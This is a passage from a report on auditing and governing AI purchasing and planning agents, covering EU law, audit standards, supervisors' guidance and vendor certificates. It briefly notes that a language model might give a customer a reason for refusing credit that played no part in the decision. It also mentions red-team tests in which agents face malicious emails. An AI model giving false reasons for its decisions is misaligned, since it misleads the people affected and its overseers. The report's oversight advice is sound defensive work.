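This kind of performance test is one of four approaches in a framework from FEI (2026), an association of American finance executives. The others are human review, comparison with a second model, and monitoring results for unusual patterns. FEI recommends checking outcomes instead of trying to audit the AI's inner workings. COSO lists the same four approaches and adds independent validation by a third party. For the manufacturer, performance tests and human review are probably the strongest of the four, since a second model may share the first one's mistakes and an unusual pattern may appear only after the damage is done.

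COSO also suggests that companies may come to judge AI by tolerances on several measures, such as accuracy and data leakage, instead of a single pass or fail. That suits a system that always makes some errors. But a tolerance of 2 percent gives little assurance when errors have a common cause, because they can add up to a material misstatement.

### Relying on the agent's answer

How much evidence an auditor expects depends on whether management relies on the AI. According to COSO, management relies on it when the AI's output is part of the evidence that a control works. In COSO's example, an AI system matches accounting entries to documents, and a manager approves the entries after seeing only the AI's result. The company then needs to document the prompt, settings and model version, explain how it chose samples and resolved exceptions, and keep enough evidence to show that the control worked.

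In COSO's example of non-reliance, a person redoes the matching for all items, or for a sample, and records the review. Redoing every match clearly avoids relying on the agent. But if she redoes only 25 of 4,000 matches, the company still depends on the agent for the other 3,975. An auditor might reasonably treat that as reliance, so the manufacturer would be safer keeping the fuller evidence.

A better solution is to have a fixed program compare the quantity and price on the invoice with the order and the warehouse's count, and pay only if they agree. The agent can investigate the mismatches and suggest explanations, which a person then checks. The auditor can test the program a few times and confirm that nobody has changed it, and she may not need to test the agent.

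| Control | Tests the auditor may need | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed program that matches invoices | One for each kind of case | Nobody changed the program |
| Buyer who approves orders | Often 25 or more | What she compared and what she did about differences |
| Agent that matches invoices | Enough for each model version | Which version handled each invoice |

### More than a signature

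Many important controls are reviews by a manager, such as the finance chief's quarterly look at the stock write-down. A manager can sign a report without reading it, and PCAOB staff warned auditors in a 2013 practice alert that a sign-off by itself provides little or no evidence that a review worked.

The auditor will want to know what the reviewer compared the figures with, how big a difference made her investigate, what she found and what she changed. For the pumps, a useful record might read:

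"Forecast sales of 525 are 7 percent above last year's 490, which exceeds our 5 percent limit. The sales team had entered an order for 25 pumps twice. Removing the duplicate lowers the forecast to 500 and raises the write-down from €7,500 to €10,000."

The limit that triggers an investigation has to be low enough to catch a material error. If an error of 1 million euros would be material, but the finance chief investigates only when the stock's value differs from her expectation by 2 million euros, her review could miss a material error even if she does it perfectly every quarter.

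The auditor will also ask where the 490 came from. If the duplicate order had been in last year's sales as well, the two figures would have been closer and the finance chief might not have noticed anything.

COSO recommends that the decision record for a forecast include the sources, model version, known limitations and any disagreement among reviewers. It also recommends comparing forecasts with later results, which can show an auditor errors that a signature can't. For example, a forecast that has been too high in six of the last eight quarters probably needs correcting, even if it was approved each time.

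### What auditors have to go on

In October 2026, the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the main professional body for American accountants, published a practice aid on AI for auditors of financial statements. *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that one part covers companies' use of AI in financial reporting and the other covers auditors' own use of it. Auditors should find out early how far a company relies on AI, including indirectly through other business functions. This would include reliance on a planning system. The aid explains how AI differs from standard automation and how that may change the auditor's view of the risks, which include data quality, model faults, invented content, poor explainability and bias.

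The AICPA has not yet published the guidance that would help the manufacturer most. It plans to add more detail on assessing the risk of material misstatement and on judging audit evidence when a company uses AI.

The PCAOB is at an earlier stage. It asked for comments on its priorities by 15 May 2026, and Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* reports that board member George Botic specifically invited views on updating audit standards for AI. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) describes dozens of replies that put AI near the top of those priorities. Ho's *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting* reports that staff at the SEC, which regulates listed companies, don't plan detailed rules on AI in financial reporting for now but may issue reminders.

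A recent PCAOB policy statement concerns how auditors evaluate the reliability of electronic information that a company received from outside and passes on to them. It isn't about AI, but it applies to a supplier's emailed confirmation. The manufacturer should keep the original email, because an agent's summary is not the supplier's own statement.

Companies audited under international standards are also waiting for revised standards. Grant Thornton Malta's *AI And Technology In Audit* (2026) reports that the international standard-setter proposed revisions to three standards in August, including a new definition of audit evidence for a digital environment. The standard-setter's first AI guide followed in November, but it covers auditors' own tools and adds no requirements.

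Until these bodies issue more guidance, auditors have to apply standards written for people and fixed programs, and two audit firms could reasonably ask for different evidence about the same agent. Before the financial year starts, the manufacturer should agree with its auditor on which controls the auditor will test and what the logs must contain. If they wait until December and find that the log lacks the model version, the manufacturer can't go back and record it for the previous eleven months.

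## Meeting legal duties and judging a vendor's assurances

Workers and customers, like the manufacturer's auditor, may ask how the planning system reached a decision. A worker may want to know why she keeps getting night shifts, or a customer why the company refused him credit. In the European Union, both may have a legal right to an answer. The manufacturer may need the vendor's help to answer them, so before anyone asks, it should settle what the vendor will disclose.

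### Sorting uses by legal duty

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on high-risk uses, many of which are listed in an annex. The annex lists uses rather than kinds of software, so the same planning system can be subject to different rules for different decisions.

| Use at the manufacturer | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering brackets | No | Purchasing is not on the list |
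| Scheduling staff by availability alone | Probably not | It doesn't judge anyone's behaviour or traits |
| Giving the best shifts to the fastest workers | Yes | It allocates work by individual behaviour |
| Assessing whether a consumer can pay in instalments | Yes | It evaluates a person's creditworthiness |
| Setting credit terms for a large company | No | The list covers credit for people |

A stock plan therefore usually carries no duty specific to AI. Ordinary law still applies, so if the agent orders 5,000 brackets, the supplier can usually hold the manufacturer to the order.

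Staff schedules are harder to classify. The annex covers allocating tasks by a person's behaviour, traits or characteristics, so a lawyer should review any schedule that uses skills or health restrictions. The Act exempts systems that pose no significant risk and do only narrow or preparatory work, such as turning availability forms into a table. The exemption never covers profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone, for example on their performance at work.

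Most of the technical duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system. The deployer, the company that uses it, has fewer. But the manufacturer can legally become the provider, and take on those duties too, if it puts the system to a high-risk use the vendor never sold it for. This could happen if the plant manager connected the stock system to a record of each worker's hourly output and had it draw up the shifts. The owner of each decision should therefore approve new uses and new data sources, as well as any increase in the system's authority.

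The EU has postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to start in August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses on the annex's list, such as staff allocation and consumer credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

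### Transparency, oversight and explanation

Four articles of the Act matter most to someone who has to explain or supervise a high-risk system.

| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Make the output clear enough for the deployer to interpret, and supply instructions that state the system's accuracy and known limits |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it |
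| 26 | Deployer | Assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, keep the logs for at least six months, and tell workers before using the system on them |
| 86 | Deployer | Explain to an affected person what part the system played and the main elements of the decision |

Article 14 mentions automation bias. A vendor can supply a button that rejects a schedule, but only the manufacturer can make sure the plant manager has time to read the schedule first. The Act sets no minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch, so the manufacturer should test its reviewers by putting errors in schedules as well as in purchase orders.

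The right to an explanation in Article 86 applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person believes that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. One unwanted shift probably wouldn't qualify, but a year of nights might. If the manufacturer did allocate shifts by speed, a useful answer to the worker might read:

"The scheduling system ranked 20 workers for 8 day shifts, and the plant manager approved the result. You came ninth because you averaged 41 units an hour in March, while the eighth worker averaged 43."

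The worker can check the figure of 41 and point out that her machine was broken for a week. If she were told only that "an algorithm assigned your shifts based on operational needs", she would have nothing specific to contest.

Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, so it may apply before the end of 2027. The manufacturer should take legal advice on the date. A deployer that breaches its duties under Article 26 can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

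### What an explanation has to contain

Anyone who waits for the AI Act may overlook an existing duty under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. A person subject to an automated decision with significant effects can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice decided what that phrase means on 27 February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency (C-203/22).

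A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because the agency's automated assessment rated her a poor risk. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible account of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because an ordinary person can't use them. The Court suggested that telling her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different could be enough.

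Suppose a consumer wants to buy a 600-euro pump from the manufacturer in instalments. The scoring model starts everyone at 600 points, takes off 30 for each late payment in the past year and adds 2 for each year at the same address. A customer needs 560. This one has two late payments and has lived at his address for four years, so he scores

600 − (2 × 30) + (4 × 2) = 548.

Sending him that equation would probably fail the Court's test, at least for a real model with 50 terms instead of three. "Your score was too low" would also fail, because it leaves out how the company used his data. A better answer is "You scored 548 and needed 560. Your two late payments lowered your score by 60 points. With only one, you would have scored 578 and we would have accepted you." Six more years at the same address would also have been enough, but telling him that wouldn't help him.

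The word "actually" makes it risky to let a language model write the explanation. If the model refused the customer after reading his emails and then wrote that he had too many late payments, the company might be giving a reason that played no part in the decision. Testing the reason by changing the inputs would help, but nobody can write out a points table for a model that read the whole file. For consumer credit, it is safer to use a simple scoring model and have the language model only put the result into sentences.

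A vendor also cannot refuse to give an explanation just by claiming that its method is a trade secret. The Court rejected a blanket exception for trade secrets in Austrian law. A company that claims information is secret must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. The manufacturer's contract should require the vendor to cooperate, because otherwise the manufacturer could owe a customer an answer it cannot get.

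Having an employee approve each refusal may not avoid the duty either. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court decided that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A lender would therefore gain little protection from an employee who accepts every score in 14 seconds.

The GDPR protects people and not companies, so a large supplier who loses an order has no such right, though a self-employed welder might.

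### What financial supervisors expect

Banks and insurers face more detailed expectations about AI. These don't bind a manufacturer, but it can borrow from them.

In October 2026 the FSB published 12 practices for adopting AI responsibly. According to PYMNTS, four concern company-wide governance and the other eight cover the life of a system from inception to retirement. None of the practices are binding on banks, since the FSB cannot create legal obligations.

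The FSB wants firms to define in advance what triggers a request for human approval. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek news report on the final text, explains that how closely a system is supervised should depend on how important and risky its use is, and on its autonomy, complexity and explainability. The June draft gave financial transactions above set thresholds as an example of what needs approval, according to The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026).

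At the manufacturer, the triggers might be a new supplier, a price more than 5 percent above the contract price, or an order the company can't cancel. "Unusual orders" would be too vague a trigger for the release program to apply or an auditor to check.

InfoCom also reports the FSB's advice on opaque systems, which is to choose a more explainable one where that is appropriate and feasible, or to consider compensating controls. A compensating control reduces a risk that the company can't remove directly. The manufacturer's cap on daily spending compensates for an opaque forecast of bracket demand, because it limits the loss whatever caused the error. But a cap wouldn't help the customer who was refused credit, because he needs a reason. A compensating control can replace an explanation only when the explanation was meant to prevent a loss.

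Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has decided against new rules for AI. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, gives examples of good and poor practice under its existing rules. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) reports that some firms had relied on vendors' assurances without testing them. One had to redesign a product when the vendor retired the model behind it. Others had deployed AI tools before deciding who would deal with problems, so they had no clear way to escalate risks when they emerged.

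The FCA accepts that firms can't always explain a complex system in technical detail. According to *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, consumers should still know when a firm is using AI, what part it plays, what its limits are and what they can do if something goes wrong. The Court of Justice requires more than that, since a customer could know all of this without learning why the company refused him. British data protection law applies separately. Lewis Silkin also notes that the FCA encourages firms to keep an inventory of their AI agents and warns that manual review can create a false sense of comfort.

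According to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026), the regulator said that firms must report significant AI failures and near misses, and that agents need continuous, conditional assurance. The manufacturer's rule that a new model loses authority until it passes its tests is an example of such assurance.

The FCA published a second document, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), on 24 November. The regulator expects firms to show that they understand their systems, including how much autonomy these have and which controls would work "in real time and in stress situations", according to a passage quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*. The firm and its senior managers remain responsible even if a vendor supplies the agent. Penalties for breaking existing rules include fines, bans on individuals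 and prosecution.

Parts of the November page could affect the manufacturer indirectly. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that firms should consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent, and how to establish what the agent is allowed to do. If the manufacturer lets its agent start payments, its bank may ask for proof of the agent's authority. According to CNA's *AI financial services trigger regulation warning from UK watchdog*, a business can't escape financial regulation by calling itself a technology provider. A vendor may therefore need a licence if its cash planning tool starts to move customers' money, and a buyer should ask whether the vendor has one.

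US bank supervisors set out their guidance on model risk in a 2011 letter, SR 11-7. Banks were expected to keep a list of their models and have them tested by people who were independent of the developers and had enough standing to challenge what they found. In April 2026, the supervisors replaced the letter with SR 26-2, which excludes generative AI and agents because they are new and changing quickly. The new guidance would normally still cover a bank's statistical forecast of its cash needs, but not an agent that acts on the forecast. The bank remains responsible for the agent's losses, but must decide for itself what testing is enough.

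The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records that several participants from banks and insurers thought it was no longer workable to insist on understanding how a complex model turns inputs into outputs. Several suggested more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails. Banks and insurers have an interest in lighter checks, but they are probably right about language models. The argument is much weaker for the solver in a planning system, because a person can check its limits and shadow prices. A company shouldn't accept an unexplained order quantity just because the agent that delivers it contains a language model.

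Testing each part separately also misses faults in how the parts work together. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June, members of an advisory group of firms told the Bank that companies should test the whole system as well as its parts, because the models inside it can change independently.

### How firms check the AI they buy

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the FCA and published on 26 October, asked firms how they use and oversee AI. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 196 firms responded, but most of the detailed findings rest on the 105 that completed the full survey.

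| Finding | Share | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI | 86% | 196 firms |
| Have deployed agents | 80% | 105 full responses, so about 84 firms |
| Have agents with broad autonomy | 2% | 105 full responses, so about two firms |
| Rely on deep technical understanding of systems built in-house | 77% | Full survey, possibly only firms with such systems |
| Rely on deep technical understanding of third-party systems | 24% | Full survey, possibly only firms with such systems |
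| Rely on vendor assurance and contractual arrangements for highly material third-party systems | 81% | Full survey, possibly only firms with such systems |

A vendor's claim that 80 percent of these firms use agents would be true, but it would be a poor reason to let an agent spend money. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) explains that most of the agents recommend actions, while people decide and carry them out. Even counting their plans, fewer than 10 percent of respondents expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments. EY's figure of 21 percent for agents that initiate transactions came from business and government leaders in general, so the difference may simply reflect more caution among regulated financial firms.

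Firms counted in the 81 percent may run their own tests as well as relying on contracts. But the FCA's October report describes firms that didn't test, and few firms claim to understand bought-in systems well enough to judge an assurance by its technical content. Both figures on understanding come from firms' assessments of themselves, so even the 77 percent could overstate how well they understand these systems.

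Lewis Silkin reports that 94 percent of firms had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but that ongoing monitoring and periodic review were significantly less common than checks before deployment. The undocumented approval thresholds in the Medius survey suggest a similar gap in finance departments. An executive who reports confidence in the company's AI governance may be thinking of the policy, so a board member should ask when someone last tested the system.

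The survey describes only the firms that took part, and large firms heavily influence some of the results. The ten largest respondents accounted for 43 percent of all reported AI systems and 62 percent of the highly material ones. The Bank of England's earlier survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), had 118 responses and reported 75 percent adoption. The rise since then is also uncertain, because the questions and the respondents changed.

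Many firms also depend on the same few vendors. The three largest model suppliers accounted for 54 percent of reported relationships with model suppliers, and the three largest cloud and computing suppliers accounted for 79 percent in their category. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February note that vendors often change their products at short notice and that firms may have little control over this. If an update made a model misread pack sizes, the same error could occur at the manufacturer and its main supplier on the same day. The supplier's staff would then be less likely to query the order, because their own agent had accepted it.

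### What a certificate examines

Vendors often answer questions about trust with a certificate, and three kinds are worth telling apart.

| Document | What the examiner looks at | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | The vendor's controls over security and, if the vendor chooses, availability, accurate processing, confidentiality and privacy | Whether the forecast and the customer's data are right |
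| ISO 42001 certificate | Whether the vendor has an organised way of managing AI, with policies, risk assessments and reviews | Whether a particular product performs well |
| Agent certification such as AIUC-1 | The vendor's controls, together with tests that try to make the agent misbehave | How the agent behaves with the customer's data, tools and permissions |

An accounting firm writes a SOC 2 report under standards set by the AICPA. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. It is much more useful to a buyer because it lists the auditor's tests and any failures they found. The manufacturer's financial auditor may ask for a SOC 1 report instead, which covers controls that affect customers' financial statements.

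Suppose the vendor sends the manufacturer a Type 2 report for the year to March. The manufacturer should first check that it covers the planning product and not just the vendor's website. If the vendor rents its language model from another company, the report may leave out that company's controls. The report will probably also list controls that customers are expected to operate, such as removing the accounts of people who leave. If the manufacturer doesn't operate them, the examiner's conclusion may not hold in its case. If the vendor changed its model the following June, the report describes the system before the change.

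The category closest to planning is processing integrity, which covers whether a system processes data completely, accurately, on time and with authorisation. But a system can accurately process a number that is wrong. When the workshop had 140 machine hours and the planning system still used 100, all the vendor's controls could have worked, because the mistake was in the manufacturer's own data.

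An ISO 42001 certificate is less direct evidence that an individual order is right, because the certifier audits how the vendor manages its AI, such as who assesses risks and how the vendor corrects problems. A vendor can follow a careful procedure and still sell a forecast that runs 5 percent high. The certificate also has a stated scope, which may cover only one office or product line.

Agent certifications come closer because they involve testing the agent's behaviour. One of them, AIUC-1, was launched in 2025 by a company that also works on insurance for AI agents. It requires repeated tests for problems such as leaked data, invented answers and harmful tool use. It is useful to know that a purchasing agent resisted a tester's malicious email, but a general certification doesn't cover how the agent handles the manufacturer's own delivery records.

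No certificate could show that Tuesday's plan is right, because that depends on stock, prices and promises the examiner never saw. The certificates are still useful because they cover things the manufacturer can't easily inspect, such as who at the vendor can read the manufacturer's data and whether the backups work.

### What to ask the vendor for

A buyer should ask for evidence about the work that the system will do, and for rights that keep the evidence current. Lewis Silkin lists what firms in the survey try to negotiate, including audit rights, information about training data and model behaviour, incident management, notice of updates, and liability. For the manufacturer, the requests might look like this:

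| Ask for | Make sure that it includes |
|---|---|
| A test on the manufacturer's past orders | Data as they stood on each day, and months that the developers never used |
| Results for the guardrails | Violations stopped, good orders blocked, and the delay |
| Results for written reasons | The share that proved false, and how the vendor tested them |
| Complete logs | Inputs, constraints, prompts, tool calls and model versions, in a format other software can read |
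| A copy for testing | The same model and settings, with no route to suppliers |
| Notice of changes | Models, prompts and tools, with the old version still available |
| Notice of incidents | Near misses, and faults found at other customers |
| Help with legal requests | What the manufacturer needs to explain a decision to a worker or consumer |
| A way out | The manufacturer's data, rules and logs, and time to move |

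The notice period should depend on how long the tests take. Repeating them for a new model takes the manufacturer about a month, so the old version has to stay available for at least that long after the new one arrives. If the vendor offers only seven days, the manufacturer will have to either use an untested model or send the orders back to its buyers.

Liability clauses usually cover less than buyers expect. Vendors commonly limit their liability to a year's fees and exclude lost profits. If the planning system costs 200,000 euros a year and one fault causes a loss of 1 million euros, the manufacturer bears at least 800,000 of it. If the fault stops a production line, the vendor may owe nothing for the lost sales. A higher limit is worth negotiating, but the manufacturer's own cap on daily spending will probably save it more.

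The exit right should also be tested. Lewis Silkin reports that only a minority of the surveyed firms had tested their exit plans, although many considered their cloud suppliers critical and hard to replace. Once a year, the manufacturer could plan a week's orders from exported data without the vendor's system. This would show whether the export is complete and give the buyers practice.

A company that spends 200,000 euros a year may not get everything on the list from a large vendor. It can then rely less on the vendor's assurances by keeping the limits and logs in its own release program and running its own 50 test cases every morning. If the vendor won't say when the model changes and won't allow tests on a copy, the purchasing manager has good reason to keep the system at the recommending level.

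### What accountable people still lack

The gaps differ by role, and buying another product would close only some of them.

| Who is accountable | What they need | What current tools provide | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning manager | The reason for an order and a way to correct it | Re-solved plans, shadow prices, logged figures | A dependable warning when the model of the factory is wrong or lacks a constraint |
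| Finance chief | Confidence that no single fault can exceed the board's limit | Spending caps, stop switches, back-tests and live trials | Direct evidence of how often rare faults strike many orders at once |
| Buyer who approves orders | Enough time and information to catch a bad order | Exception lists, daily totals, planted errors | Published catch rates for real purchasing work |
| Risk officer | Knowledge of what a bought-in agent can do and when it changes | Permission lists, certificates, the vendor's test results | Independent tests of planning, and reliable notice of changes |
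| Auditor | Evidence that a control worked all year | Tamper-evident logs, fixed matching programs | Settled standards for evidence about agents |
| Legal or compliance officer | A true reason that a worker or consumer can understand | Counterfactuals from simple scoring models | Equally dependable reasons for a language model's decisions |
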